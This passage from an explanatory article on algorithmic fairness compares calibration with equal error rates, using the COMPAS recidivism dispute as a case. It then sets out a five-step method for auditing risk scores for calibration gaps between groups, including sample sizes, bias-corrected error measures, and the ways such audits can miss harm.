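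Calibrated scores can also give equal error rates at one threshold. Suppose one group has a 50% base rate, and half its members score 70% while the other half score 30%. A second group has a 20% base rate, and 38% of its members score about 37% while the rest score about 10%. All the scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 35% gives both groups a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 30%. But precision is 70% in the first group and 37% in the second. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out when such scores exist, and uses them to remove the gap in error rates from COMPAS while keeping it calibrated.

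The theorem still applies to average scores over the whole scale. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a calibrated model can equalise either false positive or false negative rates across groups when they are measured this way, but not both. Equalising one of them is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict came to light in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that 45% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of White defendants. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool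 was biased against Black defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, disagreed in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a higher score was about as reliable for both groups (precision was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants). Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated by race. ProPublica had compared error rates, while Northpointe had compared precision. A tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have had equal error rates, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended.

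ProPublica's counts do not show that the scores were miscalibrated against Black defendants, although it wrote that Black defendants "were often predicted to be at a higher risk" than they actually were. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of White defendants were rearrested. If the scores had overstated Black defendants' risk relative to White defendants', we would expect the Black defendants' rate to be the lower of the two. The base rates are approximate, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica processed the two-year data.

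COMPAS did have a clear calibration gap between men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five.

In all these figures, an arrest counts as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more often than White people for the same conduct, scores calibrated to arrests overstate Black defendants' risk of committing a crime.

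### Equal base rates do not guarantee equal errors

Error rates and precision can differ even when scores are calibrated and base rates are equal. Return to the invented group A, whose scores are correct, and compare it with a new group C, whose scores are also correct. Both have 1,000 people, a base rate of 15.5% and a threshold of 20%, but C's risks are more spread out:

| | Group A | Group C |
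|---|---|---|
| People with a 5% risk | 600 | 700 |
| People with a 25% risk | 300 | 120 |
| People with a 50% risk | 100 | 180 |
| People flagged | 400 | 300 |
| Precision | 31% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 21% |
| False negative rate | 19% | 23% |

Precision is higher in C because more of its flagged people are far above the threshold. Whether two groups face the same standard depends on how the system treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but precision and error rates also depend on everyone further away. Economists call this problem *inframarginality*.

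Group B, whose scores were too low, also had higher precision and a lower false positive rate than A. An auditor who saw only these figures could not tell whether a group's scores were too low, like B's, or correct, like C's.

The problem has long affected studies of human decisions. An *outcome test* compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If Black borrowers repay more often than White borrowers, the test suggests that the bank held Black borrowers to a stricter standard. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) give a counterexample in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, yet 71% of borrowers repay in one group and 64% in the other. According to *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020), the share of positive tests can also differ by race even if doctors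 apply the same standard for testing, because infection rates differ.

Gaebler and Goel recommend comparing decision rates as well as outcomes. If police search one group more often but find contraband on its members less often, that suggests they apply a lower threshold for searching that group. In data on 2.8 million police stops in California, the ordinary outcome test, which compares only how often searches find contraband, suggested discrimination against White people at a third of large agencies. The test that combined search rates with outcomes instead found consistent evidence of discrimination against Black and Hispanic people.

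The combined test is reliable only if the ratio between the two groups' risk distributions steadily rises or falls with risk. Gaebler and Goel found that this condition approximately holds in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions. It does not hold for A and C, because C has relatively more people at both the lowest and highest risk, so the test would wrongly suggest that A faces a lower threshold.

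DWP's rule for its Universal Credit ratios resembles this test, except that the department treats an inconclusive result as a pass.

### What each measure can diagnose

| Measure | What a gap between groups shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate among people with the same score | The score corresponds to different risks, so one threshold sets different standards | Whether the label is right, and whether the model ignores useful information |
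| Precision | Flags are less reliable for one group | Whether the cause is wrong scores, different thresholds or a different spread of risks |
| False positive rate | People without the outcome are more likely to be flagged in one group | Whether their scores are too high, the group's base rate is higher or its inputs are less predictive |
| False negative rate | The system misses a larger share of one group's cases | Whether their scores are too low, the group's base rate is lower or its inputs are less predictive |

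The studies of intensive care scores and of the UC Davis hospitalization model give direct evidence of miscalibration because they compared predictions or scores with patients' actual outcomes. Different base rates cannot explain the gaps in NIST's false match rates, because NIST calculates those rates using only pairs of different people.

A false positive rate is also a poor measure of how well a group is treated. Suppose police start arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and courts release them before trial because they are unlikely to commit a violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that this would lower the false positive rate for Black defendants, because the same number of people would be wrongly detained out of a larger number who would not have reoffended.

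### The case for calibration

The main moral argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that miscalibration is unfair because it leads decision-makers to treat people with the same risk differently, and that equalising false positive rates can cause the same unfairness by requiring a different threshold for each group.

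*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) considers eleven criteria and argues that calibration is the only one that fairness might require. In its example, people in two rooms each flip a coin, and a model predicts heads or tails from each coin's known bias. Nobody could make a better prediction, and the model ignores which room a person is in. But if one room happens to have more strongly biased coins, the model makes fewer mistakes there. It seems odd to call this unfair to people in the other room.

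A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the other criteria are not necessary in every case but argues that the coin example does not apply to most automated decisions today. One important difference is that nobody knows a real person's true risk. A developer's choice of which information to collect can make one group harder to predict than another.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* argues that calibration within one group does not establish what a score means for a particular person, because everyone belongs to many groups. A COMPAS score of seven meant a similar risk for Black and White defendants, but a lower risk for women than for men. Calibration by race therefore did not ensure that a Black woman's score meant the same as a White man's.

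Loi and Heitz conclude that the argument for calibration depends on who uses the score and who is harmed. The argument holds when people use scores to make their own choices, such as which film to watch, because misleading scores leave them worse off. It can fail when someone else decides and the harm depends only on whether that decision is wrong, as in their parole example.

### The case for equal error rates

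Innocent people should arguably face the same risk of a false accusation, whatever their group. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if innocent people in one group receive higher scores than those in another, they have done nothing to deserve the difference. Showing that the scores are calibrated does not answer their complaint.

Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates affect punishment. Suppose defendants with low scores get one year in prison and everyone else gets three. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is two years times the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than White defendants who did not.

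This is a serious harm, but equalising the rates can cause others. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a society that would detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of committing a violent crime. In the Broward County data, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to set the threshold at 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper's text swaps the two figures, but its conclusions require this order.) Courts would then detain some White defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk is above it. If most violence happens within communities, Black communities would suffer more of it.

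A developer could also equalise the rates by making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants harder to tell apart until the false positive rates matched. By then the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance, so who was detained depended mostly on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

Groups with equal error rates can still suffer unequal harm. In an example from Loi and Heitz, men and women are equally often misled into watching films they probably won't enjoy. The men have a 10% chance of enjoying theirs, and the women have a 40% chance. If enjoying a film counts as +1 and not enjoying it counts as −1, the men lose 0.8 on average and the women lose 0.2.

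*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing the measure based on how the score will be used. Calibration matters most when a doctor reads a risk score and applies one threshold. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates matter most for detention. A fraud check that holds up payments is more like detention than screening, because a false positive harms an honest claimant. An agency that runs these checks has good reason to publish false positive rates for each group, even if its scores are calibrated.

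## How is a group-wise calibration audit carried out?

A group-wise calibration audit compares a model's scores with actual outcomes separately for each group, focusing on scores near the decision threshold. It has five steps. Two invented groups, A and B, illustrate the result of each step. They have the same true risks, but B's scores are 0.7 times those risks, and the system flags anyone who scores at least 20%.

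### Step 1: Name the decision, the threshold and the outcome

The auditor first writes down what staff do when the system flags someone, the score that triggers the flag, and the event the score should predict. Coombs, Orlando and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction*, suggest completing a sentence: if the care team knows X will happen, it will do Y to gain Z. At their cancer centre in Utah, X was a visit to the emergency department within 60 days and Y was hospital-level care at home. They set the threshold at 20% because about 10% of visits would then need a review, the most staff could handle.

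Completing the sentence makes a badly chosen label easier to spot. A team that wants to help the sickest patients but trains its model to predict their bills would have to write "if we know that this patient will be expensive".

The auditor should also list the groups and comparisons in advance, along with the smallest gap that would matter. In their paper on *meval*, a free software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. If an auditor tests only the gaps that already look large, too many of them will be statistically significant by chance alone.

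### Step 2: Collect scores, outcomes and group membership

Each record needs the score that staff saw at the time, the outcome, the person's group and an identifier that links records from the same person. The developers must not have used these records to train or adjust the model.

The data should include a random sample of unflagged cases. If an agency checks only the people it flags, an auditor of group B would have outcomes for the 100 people who score 35% but not for the 300 who score 17.5%, who are the people the error affects. When staff check one unflagged case in ten, each checked case counts ten times in the totals. Staff can check a larger share of the cases just below the threshold, as long as they lower those cases' weights to match.

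Acting on a score can also change the outcome. If home care prevents an emergency visit, the patient's high score will look like a mistake. Coombs and colleagues therefore split 1,236 patients at random into two halves. Staff reviewed the high-risk patients in one half, and the researchers tested the model's accuracy on the other. Only 10 of the 633 patients in that second half were Black, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about the model's calibration for Black patients.

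### How many people are enough?

To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

people. At a true rate of 20%, the numbers are:

| Margin of error | People needed near the threshold, in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 250 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,540 |
| 1 percentage point | 6,150 |

Comparing two groups takes more people, because both rates are uncertain. With 250 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 7 percentage points.

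The 250 people needed from a group must all have scores near the threshold. If a tenth of the group scores in that range, finding them requires sampling about 2,500 members. If the group makes up 5% of the population, a simple random sample would need about 50,000 people to include that many members, so it is usually cheaper to sample small groups more heavily.

Estimating the whole calibration curve is even harder. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. For predicted risks below 5%, the observed rates on the curves ranged from 0% to about 30%.

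Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size from the spread of the model's scores. For the COVID-19 model, they needed 949 patients to estimate the calibration slope to within 0.15. Even with that many, calibration curves from repeated studies would differ by 5 to 15 percentage points for most scores. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives 1,056 patients for the same model and precision, and 1,181 after allowing for uncertainty about how well the model would perform.

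An audit needs numbers like these in every group, and datasets that seem large often don't have them. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes the records of 20,413 patients used to predict acute kidney injury. The patients include 14,774 White patients but only 1,584 Black and 508 Asian patients. A random sample of 511 would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

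Petersen and colleagues studied a model that predicts reoffending among young people in Catalonia. They had 4,652 records and kept a fifth of them for testing. Even after they left out groups with fewer than 100 people in the test data, the estimates for the small groups that remained were too uncertain to show whether the model was fair.

### Step 3: Measure calibration in each group

The simplest measure is the *observed-to-expected ratio*, the number of people who have the outcome divided by the sum of everyone's scores. A ratio above 1 means the scores are too low. In group B, 155 people have the outcome but the scores add up to 108.5, so the ratio is 1.43. The auditor should also report the difference in percentage points, because a ratio of 1.43 could come from an outcome rate of 15.5% and an average score of 10.9%, or from a rate of 1% and an average score of 0.7%.

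The *calibration intercept* measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. The auditor fits

log-odds(Y=1) = α + log-odds(S)

and reads off α, which should be 0. A positive value means that the scores are too low. The auditor also estimates the calibration slope, which should be 1.

The auditor then draws a smoothed calibration curve, which plots the observed rate against the score. A common method, loess, estimates the rate at each score mainly from people with similar scores. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it. For smaller samples, they consider it reasonable to report just the intercept and slope.

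Finally, the auditor compares the observed rate with the score among people near the threshold. With 1,000 people in each group, the results for A and B would typically look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.16) | 1.43 (1.24 to 1.65) |
| Calibration intercept | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.19) | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) |
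| Calibration slope | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.18) | 1.08 (0.89 to 1.27) |
| Score closest to the threshold | 25% | 17.5% |
| Observed rate at that score | 25% (20% to 30%) | 25% (20% to 30%) |

The intercept of 0.47 means that the odds of the outcome in B are about 1.6 times what the scores imply. An auditor who checked only the slope would have passed the model, because B's slope is close to 1 even though every score in the group is wrong. Multiplying low risks by 0.7 shifts them all by similar amounts on the log-odds scale, so the slope barely changes.

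An audit can treat characteristics such as age as continuous instead of cutting them into bands. Kelly and Smyth plot a model's actual and predicted error rates as smooth curves against age. Any gap between the curves shows where the model's confidence is wrong. They also average this gap to rank the variables that most need a closer look. For a model that predicts income, the gap averaged 9.6 percentage points across ages and reached 23 points at the worst age, even though the developers had already recalibrated the model with a standard method.

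Van Calster and colleagues advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a popular alternative. It sorts patients into arbitrary risk bands, often misses real errors, and produces a p-value that does not show the size or direction of any error.

### Why small groups look worse than they are

Machine-learning papers usually summarise calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, an analyst sorts people into bins by score and averages the distance between the observed rate and the mean score:

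ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |observed rate in bin b − mean score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of people in bin b and n is the total. For models with more than two possible answers, the same formula compares accuracy with confidence.

This number is too high in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores everyone near 30%. In a bin of 20 people we expect six to have the outcome, but chance will often produce four or eight. The average distance is about

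0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n_b),

which is 8 percentage points for bins of 20 people and 0.8 points for bins of 2,000. A minority group can therefore look ten times as badly calibrated as the majority when the scores are equally good for both.

Taking absolute values turns negative errors into positive ones, so chance errors that would otherwise average out across samples bias the estimate upward. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) call this "folding" in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. In one of their examples, a true error of 1 percentage point appears as 2.5 points on average. A true error of 4.5 points appears as 4.7, because chance rarely pushes the larger estimate past zero. The observed-to-expected ratio and the intercept keep the direction of the error, so they are better for a first comparison between groups of different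 sizes.

Researchers have proposed several corrections. Petersen and colleagues use squared errors, where the effect of chance is easy to subtract. For a bin of n_b people with mean score s̄ and observed rate ȳ, the corrected squared error is

(ȳ − s̄)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ) / (n_b − 1).

They average this over the bins and take the square root. They use the largest number of bins for which the observed rate still rises from each bin to the next and every bin has at least 10 people. In their simulations, this combination was less biased than the other measures they tried.

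Sadatsafavi and colleagues start from the smoothed curve instead. Their best method shrinks all the observed errors by the same factor. They choose the factor so that the reduced errors, plus the expected noise, would produce the average the auditor observed. If noise alone could account for that average, the corrected error is zero.

They tested the method on records of 40,830 heart attack patients, using one model trained on 8,830 patients and another trained on only 500. The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points:

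| Patients in the check | Larger training set, raw | Larger training set, corrected | Smaller training set, raw | Smaller training set, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The first model's raw error falls by two-thirds as the sample grows, although the model and the population stay the same. At 500 patients, a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 1.20, almost as much as the first model. The correction removes most of the excess and leaves the second model's real errors largely unchanged.

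A corrected estimate from a small group is still imprecise. In simulations with miscalibrated models and loess curves, the correction removed 72% of the average bias but brought the typical estimate only 2% closer to the truth.

### Step 4: Test the difference between groups

Group A's average score matches its observed rate. Group B's average score is 10.9% and its observed rate is 15.5%, so the calibration gap is about 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 7.6.

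That interval assumes one record per person. Coombs and colleagues had 28,433 hospital encounters from 2,385 patients, or about 12 each, and a patient whose risk the model understates at one visit will probably have the same problem at the next. If the errors within a patient have a correlation of 0.3, 12 encounters provide about as much information as three independent ones. A bootstrap can allow for this if it resamples people:

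1. Draw people at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many people as the original. Keep all the records of everyone drawn.
2. Calculate each group's calibration error and the difference between groups.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Bootstrapping does not remove the bias in absolute errors. Every resample of a perfectly calibrated group has an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero, so a bootstrap interval for a group's ECE will exclude zero whether or not the scores are miscalibrated.

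Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 12 groups there are 66 possible pairs, and even 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of tests by comparing each group with its complement. For women under 25, they define the complement as men aged 25 or over, which leaves out young men and older women. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with everybody else, which is easier to interpret.

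That paper also applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 12 tests, a p-value must be below 0.42% to count as significant. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni version, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. This version controls false alarms equally well and misses fewer real differences. The gap between A and B has a p-value of about 0.2%, so with 12 tests it would be significant under either version.

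A statistically significant gap can be small. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) sorted scores into bins and used a chi-squared test to compare how often two groups had the outcome in each bin. Three of its four types of model failed the test, and the paper called them biased. With enough data, though, a model would fail even if the differences were too small to affect anyone.

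Petersen and colleagues prefer to publish each group's results with an interval and let experts judge the differences. This gives readers more information than labeling a difference "significant". But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant, so it makes sense to publish an interval for the difference as well.

### Demographic gaps that disappeared

An audit of a deepfake detector, which estimates the probability that an image from a video is fake, shows how much these choices matter. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) initially reported significant differences in calibration by gender, age and skin appearance (whether the skin looked shiny, not skin tone), but these came from a fault in how the software calculated ECE.

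The detector's recalibrated scores contained many ties. The software sorted the images by score and split them into bins of equal size, leaving tied images in file order. Because the file listed real and fake images separately, some bins contained only real images and others only fakes, and both looked badly calibrated. In one case, every image had a score of 83.8%, and 83.0% of the images were fake. The calibration error should have been 0.8 percentage points, but the software reported 26.8.

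Biswas fixed this by breaking ties at random, and the measured error fell in every group. For middle-aged people, the worst group, it fell from 11.5 to 6.6 points. The audit then resampled whole identities, because images of the same person are not independent. The table shows how much higher the error was in the worst group than in everyone combined:

| Characteristic | Difference in ECE, in percentage points | 95% interval |
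|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.2 | −0.6 to 1.9 |
| Age | 4.5 | −1.8 to 6.2 |
| Ethnicity | 3.0 | −9.6 to 5.3 |
| Skin appearance | 1.1 | −1.5 to 1.8 |

Every interval includes zero, so the audit found no detectable difference. But it covered only 70 identities and could not rule out a 6-point difference by age, so it does not show that the detector is equally well calibrated for everyone. The estimates are probably too high, because breaking ties at random does not remove the small-sample bias in ECE, and picking out the worst group adds to it.

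### Step 5: Turn the gap into people

The last step is to calculate how many decisions the error changes. For each group, the auditor finds the score at which the smoothed curve reaches the threshold. In A, people with a score of 20% have a 20% risk, so the 20% threshold is correct. In B, people with a score of 14% already have a 20% risk, so anyone who scores between 14% and 20% should have been flagged but was not.

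In the example, 300 of every 1,000 people in B fall in this range, and about 75 of them have the outcome. If a missed case counts as four false alarms, the net harm equals 75 false alarms. The observed rate in this range could be anywhere from 20% to 30%, so the net harm could be between almost nothing and about 150 false alarms.

When a group's scores are too high, auditors can use the same method to count the people the system flags needlessly. They then multiply the result by the number of cases a year, which gives managers a figure to compare with the cost of fixing the problem.

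### What to report and when to act

Petersen and colleagues leave it to experts in each field to decide how large a gap matters. One workable rule is to use the limit from step 1 and see where the interval for the error near the threshold lies:

| Interval for the error near the threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely beyond the limit | The gap matters. Correct the scores or the threshold, and review recent decisions about people in the affected range. |
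| Entirely within the limit | The error is too small to matter for this decision, even if it is statistically significant. |
| Partly within and partly beyond it | The audit is inconclusive. Collect more outcomes for this group. |

Suppose the limit is 2 percentage points. Group B's scores near the threshold are too low by 7.5 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 12.4, so the agency should act. Group A's estimated error is zero, but its interval runs from about −5 to 5, so 300 people near the threshold are too few to show that the error is within the limit.

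The rule also changes how we read published audits. Coombs and colleagues concluded that their model appeared largely calibrated across racial, gender and ethnic groups because every group's interval included zero, though they noted that some intervals were wide. For White patients, the average score was 0.5 points too high, with an interval from 0.6 too low to 1.5 too high, which is within the limit. For Black patients, it was 6.4 points too low, with an interval from 13.4 too low to 1.1 too high. Only about 10% of encounters led to an emergency visit, so an error of 6.4 points would be very large. The result for Black patients, who made up about 1% of the sample (roughly 24 people), is inconclusive.

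An audit report should give the number of people and outcomes in each group, the label, and how staff sampled unflagged cases. It should include the results of steps 3 to 5 with their intervals, and each group's calibration curve above a chart of how many people have each score. It should also state how many comparisons the auditor made and which groups were too small to assess. Part 2 of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* notes that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends checking predictions in subgroups.

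The auditor should repeat the work when the threshold, the population or the model changes.

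## How can an audit find nothing when something is wrong?

An auditor can follow all five steps correctly and still pass a model that harms people. The recorded outcomes may be wrong or missing, the groups may be too broad, or the auditor may not know who belongs to which group.

### The record is wrong

An audit compares scores with recorded outcomes, so it cannot detect errors in the records. Suppose a model gives some people in group B a 20% risk of illness. In fact 30% of them are ill, but doctors diagnose only two-thirds of those who are. The records then show illness in 20%, as predicted, and the model passes although its scores are 10 percentage points too low. The care-management score, which predicted cost accurately, would also have passed an audit against recorded costs.

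Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this kind of error from the recorded data alone. The auditor has to know or assume something about how the records go wrong. An auditor can, for example, ask how many cases the records would have to miss before a decision changed. With a threshold of 25%, the people described above who score 20% should be flagged if the records capture less than 80% of the group's cases. Doctors who know the patients may be able to judge whether that is likely.

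A better remedy is a second measure that doesn't depend on the same process, such as a blood test given to everyone. Sometimes no such measure exists. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that courts usually have only data on arrests and convictions, which may be racially biased. Developers often respond by predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less biased. This helps only if the court wants to predict violent crime.

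### Nobody checked

Records can also be accurate but incomplete. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court or committed a crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain *selective labels*, which are outcomes known only for the cases someone chose to release, test or investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, credit and financial auditing.

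Take two invented groups with the same rate of benefit fraud. In each group, investigators start with the claims that look most suspicious, but they have checked far more claims from group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 100 |
| Claims that investigators checked | 100 | 600 |
| Frauds they found | 30 | 90 |
| Fraud rate if unchecked claims count as honest | 3% | 9% |
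| Fraud rate among checked claims | 30% | 15% |

If the agency counts unchecked claims as honest, a model trained on its records learns to rate B as three times as risky as A. Suppose a national survey shows that 10% of all claims are fraudulent, and the agency scales the scores up to match. The average score is then 5% in A and 15% in B, which is 5 points too high for B. But an auditor who scales up the recorded frauds in the same way will also get 5% and 15%, and will conclude that the model is calibrated. If the agency then uses the scores to choose whom to check, it will check B even more heavily.

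*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls leaving out the unchecked claims a naive approach. Here it causes the opposite error, and group A appears to have twice B's fraud rate because investigators checked only the most suspicious of A's claims.

The agency knows only a range for each group's fraud rate. Group A's rate would be 3% if every unchecked claim were honest and 93% if every one were fraudulent. For B the range is 9% to 49%. The agency can reasonably assume that unchecked claims are no riskier than checked ones, which narrows the ranges to 3–30% for A and 9–15% for B, but either group could still have the higher rate. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that an analyst who knows the outcomes of only selected cases cannot determine a disparity that depends on the true outcome without adding assumptions.

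Analysts often assume that unchecked people resemble checked people with similar records. They train a second model on the checked cases and use it to estimate the missing outcomes. The assumption fails if investigators chose whom to check based on something that isn't in the records, such as a tip-off.

Random checks avoid the assumption, but they cost money and bother honest people. If the agency has 100,000 claims from each group, with the same rates as in the table, about 7.8% of A's unchecked claims and 2.5% of B's are fraudulent. To measure these rates to within 2 percentage points, the agency needs about 690 random checks in A and 230 in B. These would find about 60 frauds and check about 860 honest people. The same number of ordinary checks, at their existing success rates, would find between 140 and 280 frauds.

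The burden also depends on the kind of check. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), American tax audits by mail are relatively cheap, while those in person are more extensive. The tax agency audits some returns before it sends a refund and others afterwards. A random check by mail after payment would spare honest people the wait.

Random checks are not always possible. A court, for example, cannot release dangerous defendants at random to see whether they reoffend. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too favourable where they matter most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, an auditor can at least look at the judges who release the most people, because their records are missing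 the fewest outcomes.

### The groups are too broad

If a score is 10 points too low for Indian patients and 10 points too high for an equal number of Chinese patients, an audit that groups them together as "Asian" will find an average error of zero. American health records often use such broad categories, even though diabetes is nearly twice as common among Indian patients as among Chinese patients.

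Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, tested five risk scores on 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. They compared four broad groups with the 26 narrower ones that patients could choose. Performance often varied more within the broad groups than between them, and calibration error differed significantly across the narrower groups.

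Some of the variation in performance may reflect different rates of illness. But Movva and colleagues found that the same symptoms indicated different risks in different narrow groups, so a model shared across those groups can be miscalibrated. Many narrow groups, though, have too few members to audit. Only about 20% of patients gave a group more specific than the broad one, and just 250 identified as Cuban.

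The people a model fails may also share no recorded trait. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* describes a computer search for such groups among 22,281 chest X-rays. Across the 15 clusters it found, a model's accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart ranged from 61% to 92%, compared with 80% to 94% across recorded groups. Part of this difference comes from the method, which used the model's predictions to form the clusters. The worst cluster consisted mostly of patients the model had classified as ill, so 98% of the healthy patients in it were wrongly classified.

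### Calibrated scores that ignore information

Even a score calibrated for every group on the auditor's list can be a tool for discrimination, as with the bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood. *Redlining* is the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, usually those where minorities live. An invented example shows why a calibration audit misses it. The bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 15%:

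| | Mostly minority neighbourhood | Mostly White neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 5% risk | 600 | 900 |
| Applicants with a 35% risk | 400 | 100 |
| Score the bank gives everyone | 17% | 8% |
| Share who would default | 17% | 8% |
| Decision | Refuse all | Approve all |

If the mix of risks within each neighbourhood is the same for every race, the scores are perfectly calibrated by race. Yet the bank turns away 600 good borrowers in one neighbourhood and lends to 100 bad ones in the other. These decisions also lose the bank money, which Corbett-Davies and Goel treat as a sign of discrimination. They add that an inexperienced developer could accidentally do the same harm by leaving out a useful input.

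A court could use the same trick. If the average White defendant's risk is below the level for detention, the court could give every White defendant the average score and detain none of them. Officials can also hide a double standard in categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". They can set a lower cut-off for "high risk" in one group and choose the cut-offs so that people in the same category reoffend at the same rate in every group.

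To detect this, an auditor can test whether information the model ignored predicts outcomes among people with the same score. In the example, income and credit history would separate applicants with a 5% risk from those with a 35% risk, although all score 17%. The auditor can also check how well scores rank people by risk within each group. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) gives an example of a calibrated model whose scores don't show who is riskier within one group. But poor ranking can also mean that the available inputs are less predictive for that group, so it doesn't prove that useful information was ignored.

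### Group membership is a guess

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know who belongs to which group. American lenders are not allowed to require applicants for car loans or credit cards to state their race, and DWP has too few answers to its equality questionnaire. Auditors often guess people's groups instead. The best-known method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines how common a person's surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the area where they live. Regulators used it to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

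Wrong guesses usually shrink a calibration gap because they mix the groups. If the mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of people labelled A who are really B − share of people labelled B who are really A).

The effect is worse for small groups. Suppose B is a tenth of the population and the method mislabels 20% of each group. Most people labelled B then belong to A, and a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 2.8 points.

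Guesses can also exaggerate a gap, if they go wrong in a way that is related to the model's errors. Imagine a richer and a poorer neighbourhood with 100 people each. A makes up 70% of the richer one and B makes up 70% of the poorer one. The auditor can label everyone by their neighbourhood's majority, or can weight them, counting each person in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B:

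| Whose scores are 10 points too low | True gap | Gap with majority labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in group B, wherever they live | 10 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Everyone in the poorer neighbourhood, whatever their group | 4 | 10 | 4 |

In the second row, using the majority labels attributes an error about a place entirely to a group. The weights give the right result there, but they do worse than the labels in the first row, where the model treats neighbours from different groups differently.

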